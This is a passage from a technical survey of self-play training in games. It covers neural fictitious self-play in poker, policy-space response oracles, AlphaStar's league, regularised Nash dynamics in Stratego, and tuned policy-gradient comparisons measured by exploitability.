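Each player is therefore learning a reply to a mixture of 90% the opponent's average strategy and 10% the opponent's newest reply. Heinrich and Silver connect this with a continuous version of fictitious play by Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan, in which players respond to a short-term forecast of the opponent's average. For suitable values of $\eta$, which depend on the game, forecasting makes the equilibrium more stable. But it also means that Leslie and Collins's theorem no longer covers the method.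 A best response to the mixture can fall short of the best response to the average by up to a ninth of the payoff range, because a gain on the 10% can offset a loss of that size on the 90%. This shortfall need not shrink while $\eta$ stays at 0.1.

### What happened in Leduc

The networks received only the cards and the betting history, encoded as 30 numbers, with no information about which hands are strong. With a hidden layer of 64 units, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. Larger networks did better. Heinrich and Silver's definition doesn't make clear whether 0.06 is the players' total or their average, so the total may be 0.12. Both figures are far below the 4.74 that Timbers and colleagues measured for a player who chooses at random.

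Heinrich and Silver then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The imitation memory keeps only the most recent examples | Diverged |
| The imitation memory favours recent examples but keeps some old ones | Noisy |
| $\eta$ raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | Stopped improving early |

The sliding window shows how much the method depends on averaging over a long history. A player who imitates only its recent replies partly returns to naive self-play. In the original method, the reinforcement learning memory also holds only recent games, but this does no harm because most of those games are against opponents playing their long-run average strategies.

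Heinrich and Silver also compared NFSP with DQN (deep Q-network), which had learned to play many Atari games at a human level. Setting $\eta = 1$ turns NFSP into DQN, because every player then always uses its reply. The average network is still trained to imitate the player's replies but never affects play. They tried 12 combinations of settings and reported the best. DQN's own strategy was highly exploitable, as one would expect in poker of a strategy that never randomises. Its average strategy did not approach equilibrium either.

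Averaging the record of play afterwards isn't enough if the players never practise against the average, as in the weighted rock-paper-scissors loop. Heinrich and Silver attribute DQN's failure to learning from successive games that are too similar and cover too few situations. In their explanation, an average strategy changes slowly and gives the networks steadier data.

To separate the effects of the approximations from those of the networks, they added errors to XFP. When each best-response calculation sometimes used a random action's value instead of the best action's, exploitability fell more slowly but kept falling at every noise level they tried. With a fixed step size, exploitability levelled off above zero. Smaller steps brought it lower in the end but slowed early learning.

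With a step size of 1, XFP becomes iterated best response, which did not converge in Leduc. Heinrich and Silver note that iterated best response does converge in finite zero-sum games where players move in turn and no information is hidden. If each best response is optimal at every position, including those that play never reaches, then the last move of the game is correct after one iteration, the move before it after two, and so on back to the start. Exact naive self-play would therefore eventually solve a game like Go, despite its enormous loops of strategies. A learner that improves only in the positions it visits is not guaranteed to do so.

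### Limit Texas Hold'em

Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Heinrich and Silver used networks with four hidden layers that took 288 numbers as input, along with an imitation memory of 30 million examples. They tried nine configurations and tested the best against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a fixed forced bet.

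| Opponent | NFSP's result |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost to all three by small margins. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and an expert typically wins 40 to 60 in high-stakes games online. The programs in the top half of the 2014 competition won up to 50 from each other, so NFSP would have been roughly at their level. It had learned from the raw cards and bets, without the hand-made simplifications of the game that those programs relied on.

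These results come from a version of the average strategy that always takes the most probable action. This version lost about 20 to SmooCT, while the average strategy itself lost about 50. But fictitious play's guarantee applies only to the randomised average, and Heinrich and Silver did not measure exploitability in this game.

Before NFSP was tested on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, Bowling and colleagues had essentially solved the game with CFR+. An opponent who knows their strategy perfectly can win less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand from it on average. Computing the strategy took 1,579 passes through the entire game, 900 core-years of computing and 10.9 terabytes of disk space. NFSP's networks and memories were tiny in comparison.

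### What has no proof

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that NFSP's guarantee depends entirely on the averaging network. But NFSP may not meet the theorem's conditions, because a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the true average, and more data wouldn't correct that error.

In *Actor-Critic Fictitious Play in Simultaneous Move Multistage Games*, Perolat, Piot and Pietquin (2018) designed a related form of fictitious play that learns during play, without information about the other players' strategies or rewards. They proved that it converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in cooperative games. These games are simpler, with several stages in which the players move simultaneously and no hidden cards.

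Even where fictitious play with learned replies is certain to converge, the proofs don't bound how long it takes. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this with regret-based methods, which have explicit convergence rates. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in games with hidden information, two such methods get within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of games roughly proportional to the number of information sets times the number of actions, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. No method that learns only from the results of its own games can do substantially better.

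Repeatedly training new approximate best responses also takes a lot of computation, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) points out about NFSP and its relatives. Researchers still use the approach where reinforcement learning is the only practical way to find a reply. *DiffFP* (2025) applies it to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, and represents each reply with a diffusion model, a kind of network better known for generating images. The model can represent several different good actions in the same situation, such as passing another car on the left or on the right, without blending them into one bad action.

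## 2017 to 2020: training against pools of past opponents

Researchers tested fictitious self-play mainly on poker. Programs became very strong at board games without it. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached expert level at backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself. According to *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, it surpassed an earlier program that Tesauro trained on experts' games. AlphaZero later learned chess and Go from self-play alone.

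Heinrich and Silver noted that naive self-play with exact replies would eventually solve a game like Go, despite its enormous loops. These programs' replies were far from exact, so something else must have kept them out of the loops.

### Where the loops are

Czarnecki and colleagues expect most loops to lie among middling strategies, and they suggest that the successful programs started above that level. They prove that Go contains a loop of $2^{1000}$ strategies using very odd players. Each player spends the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identification number, and it reads its opponent's number in the same way. It then looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and the designated loser throws the game. The opening has room for about 1,000 bits of signalling, so any pattern of wins and losses among $2^{1000}$ players is possible, including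 a loop. Even tic-tac-toe has room for any pattern among 47 players. A player who never gives away a winning position couldn't take part in this scheme.

Suppose a game's strategies form layers, where every strategy beats all those in lower layers and loops occur only within a layer. If the training pool contains a whole layer, a new strategy that beats every member of the pool must come from a higher layer. For a layer structured like rock-paper-scissors, the pool therefore needs all three strategies. If each layer holds a single strategy, one opponent is enough, and naive self-play keeps improving.

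Looking ahead during play, imitating human experts and choosing a suitable network can each start a program in a higher, narrower layer. In tic-tac-toe, the guaranteed length of the loops falls quickly as players look more moves ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore expect a program that starts out stronger to need less care in the choice of its training opponents. They inferred this from how developers built successful systems and did not measure which layers those systems passed through.

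"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested its proposed geometry on small games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Each game had about 1,000 players, mostly search programs of different depths, some of which tried to lose. Loops were most common among players of middling strength. The paper then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a pool with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, but above a critical size nearly all runs reached the strongest players. In the disc game, no pool size prevented cycling.

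A thousand players is a tiny sample when even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct pure strategies. But *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape among human players of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most intransitivity at middle ratings. The evidence from StarCraft II is weaker. Its players came from AlphaStar's training, and the earliest ones look like deliberate losers partly because all the later ones had trained to beat them. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found a strong correlation between strength and the number of loops in these data, but not in games such as Hex.

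The layers are only an approximation, because the programs that beat KataGo play Go worse than human amateurs and so belong in layers far below it.

### One scheme for choosing opponents

A program that can't start at a skill level above the cycles can train against many opponents instead. In the 1990s, the evolutionary computing researchers Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew kept a "hall of fame" of the best players from past generations and tested new players against a sample of them.

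Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a general scheme called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a strategy, and an oracle is any method that finds a good reply, such as reinforcement learning. Each player starts with a pool of one policy, which acts at random, and repeats these steps:

1. Train a reply to opponents drawn from the other player's pool according to a set of weights.
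2. Add the reply to the pool.
3. Play the new policy against the opposing pool and record the average results in a payoff table.
4. Use the table to choose new weights.

The weights placed on the finished policies determine the method. Putting all the weight on the newest one gives iterated best response, the exact form of naive self-play. Equal weights give fictitious play. Double oracle, an older method, treats the payoff table as a small game and uses its equilibrium as the weights.

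The difference shows up in a game that combines two earlier examples. Rock beats scissors by 2, paper beats rock by 1, scissors beats paper by 1, and a fourth action beats each of them by 0.1. Suppose the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, added in that order.

| Weighting | Weights on rock, paper, scissors | Payoffs of rock, paper, scissors, fourth action | Next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 0, 0, 1 | 2, −1, 0, 0.1 | Rock |
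| Equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, −1/3, 0.1 | Rock |
| Equilibrium | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | Fourth action |

Against the equilibrium mix of the first three actions, each of those actions earns 0, so the fourth action is the best response even if its advantage is small. Once it joins the pool, the new equilibrium puts all the weight on it, and no reply can gain anything. Starting from rock, double oracle finishes after adding three replies. Naive self-play never plays the fourth action, while fictitious play first uses it in round 52 when ties are broken in the order listed.

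Fictitious play is slower than double oracle because it can change its weights only by adding the same replies again, while double oracle recalculates them from the payoff table. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle must eventually reach an equilibrium, because no policy in the pool can gain against the pool's equilibrium. Any profitable reply must therefore be new, and there are only finitely many to add.

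Double oracle may still have to add a great many strategies before it finishes. Even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, it has to add all three. Its early weights can also be as exploitable as naive self-play. In the example above, the equilibrium for the pool of rock and paper is to always play paper, which loses every round to scissors.

Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a new reply isn't trained on parts of the game that the pool's equilibrium never reaches, so they gave every policy in the pool a minimum weight. They developed a faster version that trains a fixed number of replies in parallel, each against unfinished copies of the others.

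The researchers tested the parallel version on laser tag, in which two agents score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents that had trained together in pairs scored a combined total of about 20 points on one map. When the researchers matched agents from separate training runs, the total fell to 5.7, although all of them had trained in the same way, because each had learned to deal with one partner's habits. For agents trained with ten levels of replies, the same change of partner lowered the total only from 18.7 to 15.9.

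In Leduc poker, exploitability fell faster at first for both versions of PSRO than for neural fictitious self-play, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because its average network can learn separate probabilities for each decision, whereas PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of each hand. PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against weak fixed opponents.

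New versions of the scheme were still appearing in 2026, including *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses large language models to generate the policies.

### Measuring cycles in trained agents

In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms*, Hernandez and colleagues tested how the choice of opponents affects cycling in neural networks. Their agents played matches of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors and could remember the last three rounds. The researchers saved 100 versions of each agent during training and played every version against every other.

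| Training opponents | How the saved versions did against each other |
|---|---|
| The latest version | Beat the version just before, but alternated between winning and losing against older ones |
| All past versions, equally often | Beat most earlier versions |
| The more recent half of past versions | Beat versions inside this window but lost to those just outside it |
| A PSRO pool with equilibrium weights | Mostly improved, but versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26 |

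Each row comes from a single training run, though the authors describe the results as typical.

They also compared sets of saved versions, letting each side choose the best mixture of its own. To their surprise, the versions from naive self-play did better early on than those from full-history training or PSRO, and about equally well later. They suggested that naive self-play quickly cycles through agents that play rock, paper and scissors, and that a mixture of those three can imitate almost any strategy in this game.

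The naive learner had therefore produced a good pool, although no single version was a good player and other saved versions could still easily beat the latest one. The example with a fourth action shows that the result also depends on the game.

Drawing past opponents with equal probability makes the learner meet early versions far more often than late ones over a whole run, because early versions are available for more games. After 500 games, it will have met the first version about seven times on average, but the 250th less than once. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct this by favouring recent versions, but the cycling came back.

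PSRO was hard to tune because the user had to decide how good a reply must be to join the pool. When a reply had to win 60% of 30 test matches, the pool grew to 332 policies and training took more than two days, 95% of it spent calculating weights. With the threshold at 85%, no reply ever qualified. The starting network plays almost at random, which is close to equilibrium in this game, so hardly anything can beat it reliably.

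### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar used a much larger pool. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, but each sees only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded human games. It then trained for 44 days in a "league" that grew to almost 900 saved players.

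The developers, Vinyals and colleagues, started from fictitious self-play but found that many games against past versions were wasted because the agent already won nearly all of them. Their alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, draws opponent $B$ for agent $A$ from the set $C$ of saved players with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{B' \in C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B'])} .$$

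The usual weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Agents that are struggling use $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. With four opponents and $p = 2$, the probabilities would be:

| Agent's win rate against this opponent | Equal weights | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
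|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 69% | 28% |

In a league of 900 players sampled with equal weights, an opponent with a dangerous new strategy would appear in about one game in 900. An agent could lose to it every time and still have a high average win rate. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$, the agent plays that opponent often until it learns to win.

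The league had three kinds of agent. The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones the developers wanted to make strong:

| Agent | Opponents | When it starts again from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players, prioritised; 15% earlier main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | The current main agents, or their earlier versions when it is winning less than 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |
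| League exploiter | All saved players, prioritised | With 25% probability each time the league saves a copy of it |

A main exploiter only has to find a way to beat the current main agents, and none of the exploiters has to be a good all-round player. A copy of the main exploiter then joins the league, and the main agents have to learn to counter it.

### Strength and forgetting

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and no exploiters. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test opponents. They also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

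| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play produced a much stronger agent than fictitious self-play. Its 376-point lead on the scale used here means it should win about 72% of games between the two. But it often lost to one of its own earlier versions. The half-and-half mixture fixed this with no loss of strength. The developers call the last column a proxy for forgetting, though an intransitive loop in the game itself would also lower it.

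OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, used a similar mixture. According to Hernandez and colleagues, it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions.

Adding main exploiters to AlphaStar's league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Human data made a far bigger difference than any choice of opponents, since the rating fell from 1,540 to 149 without it. This fits the idea that a program that starts out stronger faces fewer cycles, though imitating humans also gave AlphaStar skills it was unlikely to discover by chance.

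Among the saved players, about 3 million rock-paper-scissors loops included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. These counts cover one race and include only loops in which every win rate was at least 70%. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so it seems that the main agents improved steadily and the exploiters accounted for most of the cycles.

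### How the league differs from fictitious play

Unlike Brown's players, AlphaStar's main agents weighted past opponents unequally and played at least a third of their games against current agents. The developers also deployed a single network for each race instead of sampling from all the past replies. The theorems about fictitious play therefore don't apply to AlphaStar.

Prioritised weights can still help make a single network safe. Suppose the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, and the learner currently always plays rock. Under equal weights, every action earns 0 on average, so nothing pushes the learner away from rock. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$ and draws counted as half a win, the learner plays 80% of its games against paper and 20% against rock, so scissors is the best response. If the learner adjusts its probabilities in small enough steps, it approaches the equal mixture,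 because the weights always push it to improve against whatever beats it most. Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as approximately maximising the worst result instead of the average.

This works only if the pool contains every serious threat and the learner changes its strategy gradually. A learner that switched to the exact best response each time would cycle from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, the reverse of the usual order.

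AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it over many games. The developers point out that these matches did not directly measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play.

### The league at smaller scale

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. They used 288 graphics processors, compared with AlphaStar's 3,072 specialised processor cores, and trained on a single race and map. They first copied AlphaStar's mix of agents. The main agent kept improving, but within five days almost every agent in the league was building the same few kinds of unit.

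Part of the problem was that each time an exploiter restarted from the imitation network, it had to catch up with a main agent that had never stopped training. AlphaStar's exploiters could do this within a day or two, but giving Han and colleagues' exploiters as much training would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With less training, they were too weak to expose any flaws in the main agent.

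Han and colleagues therefore started some exploiters from six specialised networks, each trained on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from earlier exploiters. One type continued from a saved exploiter that was winning between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. The new league produced a much wider range of units with the same computing power.

After 33 days, the main agent beat almost all of the league's saved agents more than half the time. At different stages of training, it played three ranked human players and lost only one game, though two of the players were using a race they didn't specialise in. It could still adapt too much to a single strong opponent. Because one exploiter always followed a wall with an air attack, the main agent for a while built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, before seeing any aircraft.

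Later work suggests that AlphaStar's league training left weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, note that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive buildings. They trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days and found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. Their improved system, ROA-Star, directed exploiters towards particular strategies and trained agents to scout and predict what the opponent was building. After the same training time, ROA-Star won 44% of games against its most difficult opponent among the saved players, while the AlphaStar copy won 1% against its own most difficult opponent.

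Huang and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to beat ROA-Star over repeated games, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches had not tested. Three professionals each played 20 games against a version of ROA-Star that had trained for longer, and tried different ways to beat it. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits. It finished 10–10 against two of them and beat the other 12–8.

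## 2018 to 2026: rival remedies and direct comparisons

Fictitious play makes only the average of a player's past replies hard to exploit, and averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't produce a network that plays the average of their strategies. A program therefore has to store every past reply and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate them all, as neural fictitious self-play does. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that neural fictitious self-play kept two memories, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game it was learning.

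Neither would be necessary if the current strategy itself approached equilibrium. It can't under fictitious play, because each reply is a single action. Even a learner that changes its probabilities gradually usually cycles.

### Why gradual learners circle the equilibrium

Many gradual learners use a rule called follow the regularised leader. At each moment, the player chooses the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises

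$$y \cdot x - h(x),$$

where $y$ lists the total that each action would have earned so far, and $h$ is a regulariser, a function that is lowest for an even mixture. Without $h$, the player would put all its weight on the action with the highest total, as in fictitious play.

In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied two such players in continuous time. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, then from almost every starting point the players keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began. This is true for any standard regulariser, even if the players use different ones.

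Rock-paper-scissors shows why. With the most common regulariser, $h(x) = \sum_i x_i \log x_i$, the rule becomes the replicator dynamic, in which the logarithm of each action's probability rises at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Against a copy of itself, the player averages 0. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log r = s - p, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log p = r - s, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log s = p - r.$$

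The three right-hand sides add up to 0, so the product $rps$ never changes. For a learner that starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the product is 0.03. At equilibrium it is 1/27, or about 0.037, so the learner can never reach equilibrium. The exploitability of two such learners varies between 0.29 and 0.60 in each cycle.

The average strategies do converge. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that each player's regret per unit of time is at most a constant divided by $t$, so the exploitability of the average strategies falls at least as fast as $1/t$. We therefore can't tell from low regret whether the current strategy has settled.

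Regularised learners gradually abandon any actions that no equilibrium uses, then circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that beats each of the others by 0.1, they therefore converge to the fourth action, which naive self-play never reaches.

### Turning the circle into a spiral

Perolat and colleagues make the current strategy converge by changing the rewards. Each player has a reference strategy $\mu$ and pays a penalty for choosing actions more often than the reference does. A player with strategy $x$ who chooses action $a$ against an opponent's action $b$ receives

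$$\text{payoff} \;-\; \eta \log\frac{x(a)}{\mu(a)} \;+\; \eta \log\frac{x'(b)}{\mu'(b)},$$

where $x'$ and $\mu'$ are the opponent's strategy and reference, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term hands the player whatever penalty the opponent pays, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Suppose the reference in rock-paper-scissors is the equal mixture. The learner now gets less reward for an action it plays more than a third of the time and more reward for one it plays less often, so the product $rps$ rises to 1/27. The learner still circles the equilibrium, but each lap is smaller than the last. With $\eta = 0.2$, a lap close to the equilibrium cuts the learner's distance from it to about a ninth of what it was.

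*Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (2024) explains a similar method through the eigenvalues of the motion near equilibrium. In the ordinary replicator dynamic, these are purely imaginary, so play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Adding a small, constant pull towards other actions, like mutation in biology, gives the eigenvalues negative real parts, so the distance shrinks. In the experiments, one version of the method still converged in variants of rock-paper-scissors with five and nine actions.

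The penalty worked perfectly in the example because the reference was already the equilibrium. In the weighted game, where rock wins 2 from scissors, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With the equal mixture as the reference and $\eta = 1$, the learner spirals into the point that smoothed replies reach at a temperature of 1, where exploitability is about 0.27. *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (2022) reports the same trade-off in another biased version of rock-paper-scissors, where players with stronger mutation still converged, but to a point further from the equilibrium.

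The solution is to move the reference. Once the learner has settled, its current strategy becomes the new reference and training continues. In the weighted game with $\eta = 0.2$, starting from the equal mixture, this gives:

| Resets so far | Rock, paper, scissors where the learner settles | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289, 0.487, 0.224 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.249, 0.511, 0.240 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.247, 0.502, 0.250 | 0.017 |
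| 3 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.251 | 0.004 |

Perolat and colleagues proved that this sequence converges to an equilibrium, because every reset that changes the strategies reduces their KL divergence from that equilibrium. Exploitability can still rise temporarily. With $\eta = 1$, it goes from 0.27 to 0.31 after the first reset.

### Stratego

DeepMind used this method, called regularised Nash dynamics or R-NaD, to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces and cannot see the types of the opponent's pieces until they meet in battle. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of possible arrangements at about $10^{66}$ per player and the size of the game tree at $10^{535}$. In their view, training against past versions, as AlphaStar's developers had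 done, helped but lacked theoretical foundations and was hard to tune.

DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself, without using human games or search. It won over 97% of its games against existing programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the website Gravon and won 42, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking.

DeepNash plays its current strategy, so it doesn't need to compute an average of its past strategies. But its network always gives every action some probability, which led to occasional blunders, so the developers added steps to remove very unlikely actions. The convergence proof doesn't cover a neural network with these additions. The developers also couldn't measure exploitability, because finding a best response in Stratego is intractable. The main evidence that DeepNash is hard to exploit is therefore its record against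 opponents who had two weeks to find a weakness.

### A large test with exact exploitability

Policy-gradient methods, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, adjust a network's action probabilities directly to raise its payoff. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Each update aims to earn a high payoff while keeping the new strategy close to both a reference strategy (the "magnet") and the previous strategy.

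In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues noticed that older policy-gradient methods already have similar parts. PPO, one of the most widely used, limits the size of each update and can include an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the action probabilities spread out. This bonus works much like a penalty for moving away from the equal mixture. The researchers therefore hypothesised that properly tuned PPO and its relatives would do at least as well as methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which reduces regret separately at each decision.

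Earlier studies had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that calculates it exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. One is a version of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, played on 3×3 boards where players can't see each other's moves. They divide the total by two, so the worst possible exploitability is 1.

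They tested neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, R-NaD, a CFR-based method called ESCHER, and three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD). They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three runs per setting. They then gave the best five settings ten new runs each, to avoid choosing settings that had merely been lucky. In total, they did 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

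The three generic methods were the least exploitable overall and performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched or came close to them but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, though it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex.

PPO trained against its latest version, as in naive self-play, but it did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, so these results don't show that plain naive self-play works well. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which may explain why PPO had looked weak in earlier comparisons.

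Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact fictitious play and CFR on the four board games, without any networks. After 512 iterations, their exploitability was:

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

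In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. Discounted CFR gives less weight to early regrets. In dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, and every method found an equilibrium. In the other three games, fictitious play was far behind even with perfect replies and perfect averaging, so approximation errors can't be the only reason its neural version struggles.

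### How far the result goes

The test favours policy gradients in several ways, as its authors acknowledge. Four of the five games are similar. The only fictitious play method tested is the original neural version from 2016, although researchers have since published many variants. The search for settings mostly stayed within a factor of eight of the defaults, some of which came from examples for much smaller games.

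The limit of ten million steps may matter most, and a longer run might narrow the gap. In early experiments, every method still seemed to be improving at that point. Neural fictitious self-play normally collects examples for its average strategy in only 10% of games, so it gets about a million examples from ten million steps, fewer than the number of information states in any of the five games.

Training each reply for longer didn't help PSRO. Allowing up to 160,000 training games per reply instead of 8,000 raised exploitability among the best tenth of settings in all four board games. The total number of steps was fixed, so longer training meant fewer replies.

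The ranking also doesn't follow the strength of the convergence proofs. R-NaD provably converges to an equilibrium in its idealised form, while MMD with a fixed magnet does not. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that MMD's exploitability stays above zero in the long run. MMD still did better than R-NaD in most of the tests, probably because ten million steps are too few for this difference to matter. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a convergence guarantee for another policy-gradient method in games with hidden information. The guarantee applies to the best strategy found during training, which may not be the last one, and the convergence is to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

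By September 2026, Holeček and Lisý took it as established that well-tuned policy-gradient methods reach excellent strategies when simulating games takes few resources. They designed NashDreamer for cases where playing real games takes a lot of resources. It learns a model of the game and trains R-NaD or MMD partly on games generated by that model, which improved results early in training.

### Recent uses of fictitious play

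Fictitious play can be combined with any method that finds a good reply. *DiffFP* represents replies with diffusion models for tasks such as car racing. It stores all past replies and draws opponents from them with the weights that fictitious play prescribes, so no network has to be trained to imitate the average. When the learner started behind, it caught up or overtook in 12 of 20 races, compared with 3 for another method that generates actions in a similar way. Against groups of unfamiliar opponents, it crashed in 4 of 20 races, compared with 11.

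These results are stronger evidence for diffusion models than for fictitious play, because all the competing methods learned their replies inside the same fictitious play procedure. The races also show that estimates of exploitability can mislead. Exploitability seemed to converge for two of the other methods, yet one produced cars that drove in small loops and the other produced cars that often left the track. A bad strategy can appear safe if the opponent used to measure its exploitability also drives poorly.

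Other recent systems also use an opponent pool but weight it differently. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a fixed probability for the latest saved version and spreads the rest evenly over earlier ones. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, includes agents that play 80% of their games against their current version. For the remaining games, they choose each opponent with probability proportional to the square root of their chance of losing to it. In the earlier AlphaStar example, where the agent's win rates against four opponents are 100%, 80%, 50% and 20%, this rule would give probabilities of 0%, 22%, 35% and 44%. These are much more even than under AlphaStar's rule with $p = 2$, which gives the hardest opponent 69%.

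Training against a pool of earlier versions doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, PPO agents that trained against their current version won 43.5% of games against the hardest of three test opponents, while those that trained against earlier versions won 40.6%. With a different learning method, the figures were 32.5% and 28.8%. The authors think current opponents give a sharper learning signal, while older ones add variety that is less relevant. These agents trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, within the range that worked best in Rudolph and colleagues' games. But the test measured strength against fixed opponents, so it doesn't show which agents were harder to exploit.

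The choice of test opponents can even reverse a ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares training recipes for a card game with chance and hidden information. One recipe reserved a minimum share of training games for fixed opponents instead of saved versions of the agent. Its agents did better than those from any other recipe against two language models, a random player and a rule-based player. But when 20 trained agents played each other, the same agents had an average place of 17.7. Agents from another recipe had an average place of 5.4, but did worse than the first recipe's agents against all the outside opponents. There were only three agents from the first recipe and nine from the second.

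### Attacks on Go programs

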